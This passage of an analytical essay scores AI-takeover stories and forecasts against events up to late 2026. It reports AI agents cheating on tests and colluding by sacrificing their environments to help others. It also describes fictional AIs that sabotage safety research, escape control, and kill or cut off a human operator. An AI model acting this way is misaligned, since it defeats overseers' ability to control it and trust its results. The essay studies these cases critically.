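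The results are hard to interpret. In METR's tests, o3 cheated about 40 times as often on the first set of tasks as on the second. That looks like a habit that some settings trigger, but an agent with a fixed goal might also cheat only where it was likely to succeed. Some ExploitGym agents sacrificed their own test environments to pass information to others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have done that, but one that wanted the whole group to succeed might have.

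AI agents also don't take every opportunity to cheat. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. An agent trying to get Lean to accept a proof could either write a correct one or exploit a bug in the checking software, and by 2026 AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how this worried some users, but Breitner, who writes proof-checking software, had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

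### Takeoff speed, secrecy and rivals

In the Omega Team story, AI takes over AI research at nine on a Friday morning. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings from the company's own models. But if it is even approximately right, AI is already speeding up AI research, and the change has been rapid.

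A simple calculation shows how far this is from Prometheus. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work in no time at all, while people do the rest at their old speed. If the steps have to happen one after another, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

If AI does 26% of the work, research goes about 1.35 times as fast, so six months of research would take about four and a half. To make research 100 times as fast, AI would have to do 99% of the work. The true speedup in August could have been larger, because Claude may also have helped with work that people led, or smaller, because people still had to supervise Claude and wait for experiments to run.

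The calculation also shows why it is too early to reject a fast takeoff. Raising AI's share of the work from 26% to 50% increases the factor only from 1.35 to 2, while raising it from 98% to 99% increases the factor from 50 to 100. Progress could therefore be slow while people still lead most of the research and very fast later. The story's timetable can be properly tested once an AI can do nearly all of the work without people.

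Some progress has been much faster than forecasters expected. Shortly before an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026, the forecast on Metaculus was that it would be solved in 2035. As recently as July, the forecast had been the 2040s. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks people really expected a solution somewhat sooner, because many forecasters don't update their numbers. Even so, they were wrong by years. This is a good reason to doubt confident claims that AI will improve slowly, but a fast takeoff would require a similar jump in practically every field within days or weeks.

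The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the claimed proof of the hypothesis with a Claude model that the company had not released. Alpöge's timeline ends on November 16, and he announced the proof on November 20. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge wrote of a constraint on the timing, which he had discussed with Anthropic's leaders. So a leading company does keep some of its best models to itself, at least for a while, but it also publicizes what they can do.

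The Omegas, by contrast, sell what Prometheus makes and hide that an AI made it. When people start to speculate that their media company has a powerful AI, the team spends a small fraction of its revenue on a disinformation campaign and hires human screenwriters as cover.

Outsiders could check Alpöge's proof, but they had to take his word for other things. He said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Häggström repeated the figure, and so did the AI critic Marcus (2026) in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days after the announcement, Alpöge admitted that the figure was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Nothing important depended on the joke, but it shows that even an open announcement can leave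 the public with a false idea of what happened inside a company.

The evidence against a single leader is clearer. Alpöge's timeline begins with a rival's contribution, a result OpenAI announced on October 6, and Anthropic's proof came only 41 days later. On the day he released the proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes that solution as stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

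A 41-day lead makes a company about 8% more capable than its rival if capability doubles every year, and nearly 60 times more capable if it doubles every week. This difference was behind the disagreement between Hanson and Tegmark. Tegmark said that one power would probably control the world *if* there were a rapid intelligence explosion, so the close competition of 2026 doesn't show that his prediction failed. It would fail if AI went through such an explosion and several companies were still close together afterwards.

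### Asking an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis

Another of Bostrom's examples came unusually close to a real test. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines an AI whose final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and which turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook credits an earlier version to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory. In that version, a program designed to solve the problem takes over the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly" comes from Minsky.

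The Riemann Hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x has a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Up to a million, this gives about 78,627 primes, and the actual number is 78,498. The difference of 129 is well below 1,000, the square root of a million. Under the hypothesis, however far people count, the difference will never be much larger than the square root of the number they reach.

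Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis without destroying the solar system. Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, as about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the developers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct.

Bostrom's claim was conditional, so this doesn't refute it. He described a superintelligence whose final goal was to settle the hypothesis and that was powerful enough to take whatever it needed. Claude was not powerful enough to take over the solar system, and nobody has shown that settling the hypothesis was its final goal. Marcus stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. Alpöge wrote that he set the direction and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

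The fact that the solar system survived the proof is no evidence for or against his claim, because nobody had built the machine he described.

The verdict changes with a looser condition. In the LessWrong entry, people have only asked an AI to prove the hypothesis, which Anthropic had done. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but made significant progress on a related problem. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. The prediction that such a request would lead any capable AI to seize all available resources was therefore wrong.

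Anthropic's transcript *How the one-half result was found* (2026) shows part of this work. It follows one Claude sub-agent, a copy of the model briefed by another copy, as it worked for three hours and 34 minutes on the night of August 3. When the approach in its brief failed, the sub-agent found a use for the same mathematical object that the brief had not suggested. It departed from its instructions, as the ExploitGym agents did, but it made no network calls and stayed on the problem. This is encouraging, though a weak system with a bad goal might behave just as well.

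The November proof does refute the claim that only a machine like Bostrom's could solve a problem this hard. Bostrom and Minsky never said so, but a reader could easily infer it from a story in which the AI needs a planet's worth of hardware. Expert guidance was not always necessary either. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. This affects the probability of disaster, because people have less reason to build a dangerous kind of machine if a safer kind can do the same work.

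A dangerous machine might not stop once it had a proof, even though a proof seems like a natural finish. As with Bostrom's million paperclips, it could never be absolutely certain that it had succeeded. Mathematicians had the same doubt about Alpöge and Claude's proof, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran four checks of his own. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that an independent checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and statements.

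Suppose each check has a 1% chance of missing a mistake, independently of the others. The chance that three checks all miss the same mistake is then 0.01³, or one in a million, and a fourth check would cut it to one in 100 million. People eventually stop checking because they have other uses for their time and computers. An AI that cared only about settling the question would have no other use for them, so it would keep checking. The danger in Bostrom's example comes from this lack of any competing goal, which the November proof did not test.

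### When misses are illustrations and hits are vindication

Yudkowsky saw the proof as a warning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he said the hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, not yet good enough for weapons. He expected the methods to work for anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI", which is the main mechanism of the Omega Team story. His argument is plausible for the parts of AI research that a computer can score quickly, but less so for experiments that take months.

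Within days of the proof, a reader could find support for opposite conclusions, because AI had solved the problem, as people worried about AI had feared, but no catastrophe had followed. If a defender of the stories says that the proof vindicates them, but answers that the example was only an illustration when a critic points out that the solar system is intact, then nothing could count against the stories. Yudkowsky did not argue this way in the post. He was discussing what AI can do, and he said that it was not yet deadly.

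Critics can guarantee their conclusion just as unfairly by counting the absence of paperclip factories as a failed prediction, then dismissing the ExploitGym agents because they have nothing to do with paperclips.

This way of scoring is a mistake in probability as well as unfair. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true and is about to check a piece of evidence that is equally likely to turn out to be a hit or a miss. If a hit would raise the chance to 30%, a miss must lower it to 10%, because the two possible results have to average out to the original figure:

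0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%

If the reader planned to stay at 20% after a miss, the average would be 25%. Before seeing any evidence, the reader would already expect to become more confident, which makes no sense.

However, a hit and a miss can change a claim's probability by different amounts. If a hit has a 10% chance and would again raise the probability from 20% to 30%, a miss should lower it only to about 19%. A writer who puts an unlikely mechanism into a story should therefore lose little credibility if it doesn't appear soon, and gain more if it does.

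To score a claim fairly, the reader should write down the claim, its condition and what would count as a miss before checking what happened. A match should count in the claim's favor only if a mismatch would have counted against it. If the condition hasn't been met, the claim gets no score. The more surprising the result, the more credit or blame the claim should get.

Under this rule, Thompson's matches with AI dubbing and AI cartoons don't count in Tegmark's favor if his defenders would have called their absence irrelevant. In that case, the Mechanical Turk detail doesn't count against him either. The table applies the rule to the main mechanisms and outcomes, and to the paperclips.

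| Claim | What would count as a miss | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's goal is paperclips | Nothing, since any object would do | No credit or blame |
| Training can produce behavior that designers did not intend | Years of training and testing without such behavior | Hit |
| An AI could have one fixed final goal and resist any change to it | Good evidence that training can't produce such a goal | Not settled |
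| AI will speed up AI research | Capable AI that gives researchers no help | Hit, by Anthropic's estimate |
| Once AI can do AI research alone, it becomes vastly superhuman within weeks | A rise that takes years | Condition not met |
| After a rapid intelligence explosion, one power controls the world | Several rivals that stay close together | Condition not met |
| A superintelligence with a worthless final goal destroys humanity | Such a machine that leaves people alive | Condition not met |

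The two successful predictions deserve different amounts of credit. Designers had seen software exploit badly chosen targets long before 2025, so reward hacking in general was not surprising, though hundreds of agents breaking out of a test would have surprised more people. Good had already proposed that AI would speed up AI research, so Tegmark deserves little credit for that idea.

Häggström's prediction about the Riemann hypothesis shows that a hedged claim can earn credit. At a seminar in September 2025, someone asked him whether a human or an AI would solve it. He said he would put his money on AI, and that AI would be involved if anything happened in the near term. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) calls this "Not such a bad prediction, in retrospect". He could have been wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another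 mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. If the proof had been correct and had appeared a few months earlier, Häggström's prediction would have failed.

A failed numerical forecast is even harder to excuse, because it can be scored and can't be defended as a thought experiment. Mowshowitz reports that Claude gave a 0.05% chance that an effort like Alpöge's would succeed within a 40-day window, and said that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. If the forecast covered the November proof, its Brier score is (0.0005 − 1)², or about 0.999, where 1 is the worst possible score.

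Bets also settle in advance what counts as a failed prediction. In a comment on Aaronson's post, a reader recalled betting another reader a penny that someone would resolve the hypothesis by the end of 2027. People who disagree about the Omega Team could do something similar for the claims whose conditions nobody has met. For example, they could agree now on how many months AI has to become vastly superhuman once it can do AI research alone. If it took longer, they would count Tegmark's timetable as wrong.

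## Whether stating a scenario's purpose prevents misreading

Tegmark put most of his cautions in a footnote and a later chapter, and Nautilus printed the story without them. Several writers have tried saying clearly at the start what a story is for, but readers still disagreed about what the writers had claimed, so badly placed cautions can't be the whole problem.

### A best guess that its author expected to fail

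In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about AI. He said at the start that he wanted it to be "as realistic (to me) as I can currently manage". He imagined 2022, then asked what would follow in 2023 if 2022 had gone that way, and continued like this through 2026. He also warned that he had made up many details and "fully" expected reality to diverge quickly from the story.

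The essay gives dates but no probability. As a test of his judgment, Kokotajlo said that anyone who took its divergence from events as evidence against him should produce their own story from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate. Asking for a comparison is fair, since forecasters need a baseline too, but hardly anyone had written such a story, so this rule would have excused almost any result. It also leaves out people who had judged, perhaps correctly, that nobody could foresee so much detail.

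In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (February 2025), an outside reader graded 35 of the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were completely right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share that was completely right fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. The most impressive claims included an estimate of the computing power that the largest training run would use, and the worst included a prediction that new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024.

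The grader spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition. Kokotajlo hadn't listed his claims, so the grader had to, turning the sentence "The hype is building" into a prediction about 2022. Turning a story into predictions can introduce errors, as an experiment with OpenAI's model o3-mini showed. The model turned a passage about Chinese propaganda from the story's 2024 section into a prediction for 2030, a date Kokotajlo hadn't given. It also graded a prediction for 2030 as though that year had already passed.

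Kokotajlo went over the essay with the editor Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He told her it was his best guess, though not a prediction in the sense of being confident that everything in it would happen. She called it "frighteningly accurate". He had foreseen that programs for predicting text would become chatbots, then systems that reason in text before answering, and then agents that carry out tasks.

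Kokotajlo conceded that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories and had "basically missed" on propaganda. In his scenario's 2026, AI-driven censorship and persuasion have split the internet into separate territories, and a Christian Coalition runs its own email and payment systems. He told Collier that if users had divided more completely between the social networks X and Bluesky, he would have said, "I called it." That would have been generous because, as Collier pointed out, Kokotajlo had presented the split as a result of advances in AI, and Elon Musk didn't need those to buy Twitter.

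The essay's label also left out where the story was heading. In a later comment, Kokotajlo said that his median date for AGI when he wrote it was about 2029, and that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. He thought many readers who expected AGI to take 20 years or more had found the story reasonable without noticing its direction. Anyone who gives him credit for his account of 2022 to 2026 should therefore also judge him on the takeover, which he disclosed before 2027.

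### A most likely year in the title

Kokotajlo in a sense finished the story in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In it, a company called OpenBrain automates programming early in 2027, and its AI then speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence by the end of the year. Insiders find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, somebody leaks a memo to The New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down and switch to a safer design, and humanity survives, partly through luck.

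The introduction says that being concrete means "depicting one of many possible futures", but also that "our goal is predictive accuracy". The scenario is therefore a forecast, though not a confident one. Thousands of dollars in prizes were also promised, partly to encourage people to write rival scenarios.

In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something that detailed. When they started writing, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, but the whole team still considered 2027 the most likely single year, or close to it.

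The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance is 45% by the end of 2028 and passes 50% during 2029, so the median is 2029. A scenario set in 2027 would be a reasonable choice for this forecaster, but it would probably turn out to be wrong, because there is an 80% chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

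The same is true of smaller details. The authors had to give the AI some particular goal, and Lifland recalled that they thought the one they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Nor could they simply choose the likeliest event at every point. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, the likeliest story of any month leaves it out. Over three years, though, the chance that it happens at least once is

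1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67

or about two in three. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few strange events. He also saw that each one would have given critics more ammunition, because that exact event would probably never happen.

### How the year became a promise

In late 2025, the group published a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world. Inc.'s headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", but even in the scenario's worse ending, AI doesn't kill people until 2030.

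AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and Inc. had implied its authors were once confident about 2027, when they had stressed their uncertainty several times. Several newspapers had also made the change look larger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median, or with a figure that the new model produced from median assumptions. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. His most likely year had moved less, to about 2028 or 2029 according to Lifland. Some of the numbers that journalists attributed to Kokotajlo were Lifland's.

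The authors accepted part of the blame. They hadn't displayed the old medians or the new most likely year very prominently, so they called the comparison "tricky". They added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. The model's website already stated that the default figures were Lifland's, but they changed the default to Kokotajlo's because journalists assumed the figures were his anyway.

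Lifland told Filan that the title had drawn more attention to the date than the team expected. He also said the authors had worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. The two endings show that the authors were unsure whether humanity would survive. But they don't show the authors' uncertainty about when AI would automate programming, because the story divides only after that happens, early in 2027.

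The headlines about a delay soon became outdated as well. By April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His median for AGI had changed far more in earlier years, from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 when the scenario came out, then to 2035 by January 2026. Changing a forecast as evidence arrives is good practice, but changes this large suggest that readers shouldn't rely heavily on any one date.

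### Grading a scenario by its speed

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It mostly compared the pace of AI progress with the pace in the story, and estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The result can be turned into a new date. In the story, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence takes up 2027, so it begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after. At 65% of the pace, these become

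21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

which means late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what they had predicted. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later thought the lead was two months at most.

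Even numerical predictions weren't always clear. The authors track the length of programming tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their original model that matched the story's timetable, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph they had publicized, which contained an error. A critic who had seen only the graph could fairly say the authors had missed, even though their model was close.

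By the summer, reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third author. Part of that improvement may have come from their removal of older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which they had done badly. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed is reasonable when measuring current speed, but the resulting figure no longer describes how well the whole scenario has done.

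They also reported clear failures. In the story, China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority, but they saw no sign of this. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in a public survey, though they wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure.

The same update changed what their current forecasts mean. They had been unclear about whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, and decided on the second. That question is reasonable and arguably more useful, but if governments now delay AI by several years, a late arrival won't count against the new forecasts. It would still count against the original scenario, which included officials and executives deciding whether to slow down, so their decision was part of the prediction.

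The creator of *AI 2027 Tracker*, who has no connection with the authors, also grades the predictions. Each has its own page with evidence for and against it, one of six grades from "Confirmed" to "Not Yet Testable", and a note on what would change the grade. This is more useful than a single percentage. When a writer at Second Thoughts discussed a very low score for how much AI speeds up AI research, for example, one of the graders had to explain that it mostly reflected a revised estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start, which the authors had misjudged.

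Some of the remaining predictions are easy to check. The scenario has the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualized revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, well above the predicted $55 billion, but its share sale valued it at only a little over half of the predicted $2.5 trillion. Predictions for the year the scenario is named after can't be checked yet because that year hasn't begun.

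The group's next large project had a different purpose, which the words "We recommend" make clear. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen and his colleagues call for an international deal to slow the race to superintelligence so that it takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. If the United States and China never sign such a deal, the group will have failed to persuade them, but it won't have made a false prediction. It could still be wrong about the conditional claim that a slower race would be safer.

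### When only the ending is a forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares tried to separate their prediction from the details of the story they used to illustrate it. In the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company builds an AI called Sable, which escapes its makers' control, quietly gathers money and human helpers, and eventually causes humanity's extinction. They present this plot as one of many ways extinction could happen. They say they can't foresee how events would unfold, but they are confident that the result would be extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods.

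This is harder to read correctly than a label that covers a whole story, because a reader has to treat Sable's actions as illustrations and the extinction as a serious conditional forecast. Reviewers argued about the actions anyway. Alexander, who had helped write AI 2027, thought the plot relied too much on an invented technical advance that makes Sable suddenly more capable. Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the authors don't do enough to defend the idea of such a leap.

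Critics can legitimately object to the leap in a story labeled an illustration if a takeover is much less likely without it. A defender could reply that AI companies keep finding new techniques, and that the one in the story stands for whichever comes next. That reply works if any ordinary advance would make the takeover possible. But if the plot needs an unusually large one, the leap is a premise of the argument, as the fast takeoff is for Tegmark, and critics can dispute it.

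The forecast itself is also difficult to score. It is conditional and has no date, and if it came true, nobody would be alive to confirm it. People can check only the claims that support it, such as those about whether developers can reliably choose an AI's goals.

### The drone that never flew

A story can also lose its label before anyone writes it down. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on the future of air combat, held in London on May 23 and 24, 2023. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), published on the society's website, reported his talk under the subheading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

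According to their account, an AI-controlled drone in a simulated test had to destroy missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each attack. The AI had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred result. When the human refused permission, it attacked the human. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes Hamilton's next words: "We trained the system – 'Hey don't kill the operator – that's bad.'" The drone then destroyed the communications tower the operator was using to stop it.

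No such test had taken place. On June 2 the society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had described a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) quotes more of his statement, in which he said the Air Force had never tested any armed AI this way, "real or simulated".

The story illustrates reward hacking quite well as a thought experiment. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for destroying each of ten missile sites, and the operator forbids three of the attacks. It scores 70 if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator and destroys all ten sites. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces the second score to 50, so obeying scores higher. But the drone can still score 100 by destroying the tower that transmits the operator's orders, because that carries no penalty.

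If the drone needs permission for each attack, destroying the tower stops it from getting permission and earning points, so the plan works only if the drone can attack when it hears nothing. Anyone who knew this was a thought experiment could ask why an engineer would design the drone that way. Readers who believed the Air Force had run the simulation had less reason to ask, because they would assume the drone had found some way around the problem.

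Sites that had carried the story corrected it in different ways. Willison (2023) quoted the passage on his blog on June 1 and later added a note directly below it. Daily Kos put its update above the original post, which is probably the best place for it. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* has a new headline and an update at the top, but its web address still describes the drone killing its simulated operator, so a reader who saw only the link would get the original claim.

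Many people had read the story without seeing the page it came from. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces a widely shared screenshot to the society's report. The society could add a notice to its website but not to screenshots that people had already copied. Geek Native had introduced the same passage as a "hidden gem of a revelation" and asked, "has it started?"

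Some readers had reason to distrust the correction, because a label added only after a story has caused embarrassment looks like an excuse, even when it is true. The Daily Beast's *Air Force Now Claims Its Simulated AI Drone Didn’t Try to Kill* described Hamilton as "backtracking". The official explanations were also hard to reconcile. Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator* reports that the Air Force said people had taken his remarks out of context, whereas Hamilton said he had misspoken. If he had misspoken, his words were wrong, and more context would not have helped.

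### What the labels did

The table compares the four cases.

| Story | Label | Where readers found it | When others quoted or summarized it | Common reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | A realistic guess that would soon diverge from events | In the opening paragraphs | The outside grader quoted the label, then divided the story into 35 claims | A surprisingly accurate prediction |
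| *AI 2027* | One of many possible futures, aiming at accuracy | In the introduction, below a title with a year in it | Headlines kept the year and dropped the uncertainty | A firm date that the authors later postponed |
| Sable | One possible route to an ending that the authors do predict | In the book, around the story | Reviewers discussed the route as well as the ending | An argument that depends on whether the plot is plausible |
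| Hamilton's drone | None at first, then "thought experiment" | In a notice added on June 2 | Some copies gained a correction, but the screenshot had already spread | A real simulation |

Hamilton is the most clearly responsible for being misread. He described an imagined test as something "we" had done, so his listeners can hardly be blamed for believing him. Journalists could have found the cautions in AI 2027, but its authors had chosen a title that would reach many more people than the cautions would. Kokotajlo's readers in 2021 mostly understood him, perhaps because his essay first circulated among people used to discussing forecasts.

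A probability would have helped most if it had appeared next to the year. Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A newspaper can't easily present "a one in five chance by the end of 2027" as a promise, and readers can score the estimate. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, its Brier score will be 0.04, which is very good.

Alternative endings help only with the question on which they differ. AI 2027 could have shown uncertainty about timing by including one version in which automated programming arrived in 2027 and another in which it arrived in 2032. Lifland said that moving the date by even a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting. A short list of dates and probabilities at the top would have taken much less work.

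Listing in advance what would count as wrong has worked well. The authors predicted a score of 85% and revenue of $18 billion, so readers knew what they meant and can find their failures as easily as their successes. The 2021 essay had fewer numbers, and Kokotajlo told Collier that his predictions about chip factories were "insufficiently quantitative" to show how wrong he had been.

### Persuasion without accountability

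A critic could object that storytellers persuade people with vivid detail and then, when a detail turns out to be wrong, reply that they never claimed it would happen. Lifland said that scenarios make the subject feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument does. Alexander rewrote several drafts of AI 2027 to make it more engaging. If the experiments on vividness apply here, readers may become more worried because of details that the writers consider unlikely, and a disclaimer in the introduction may do little to prevent it.

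In his correction, Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and didn't need to, because the result was plausible without it. He kept his conclusion even though there was no simulation to support it. He may still have been right, since reward hacking is real, but his listeners then needed an argument about how engineers would build such a drone.

Kokotajlo said that his 2021 story wasn't a confident prediction, yet he told Collier that he had "basically called" a series of technological transitions and roughly when they would happen. He is harder to accuse of unfairly taking credit only for successes, because he also admitted that he had been wrong about propaganda. When Collier asked how much his record should increase her trust in AI 2027, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that the newer story involves more technological changes, which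 probably makes it harder to get right.

Writing a detailed story can teach its authors something as well as persuade readers. Lifland said the team spent some time trying to write an ending in which people slowed AI down for long enough to be safe even if alignment proved difficult, but they couldn't make the international politics believable. In the published version, a delay of a few months happens to be enough, though the team didn't think anyone should count on that.

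The fairest defense of a disclaimer is that it tells readers which claims to hold the author to. "One of many possible futures" doesn't do this alone, because it is true of any possible story. AI 2027 gave numbers that its writers could be held to, and they published the results, although they also chose which results to count. Lifland had hoped that the prizes would produce strong rival scenarios, but the submissions disappointed him. Better ones would have given readers what Kokotajlo asked for in 2021, another detailed story from the same time to compare with his.
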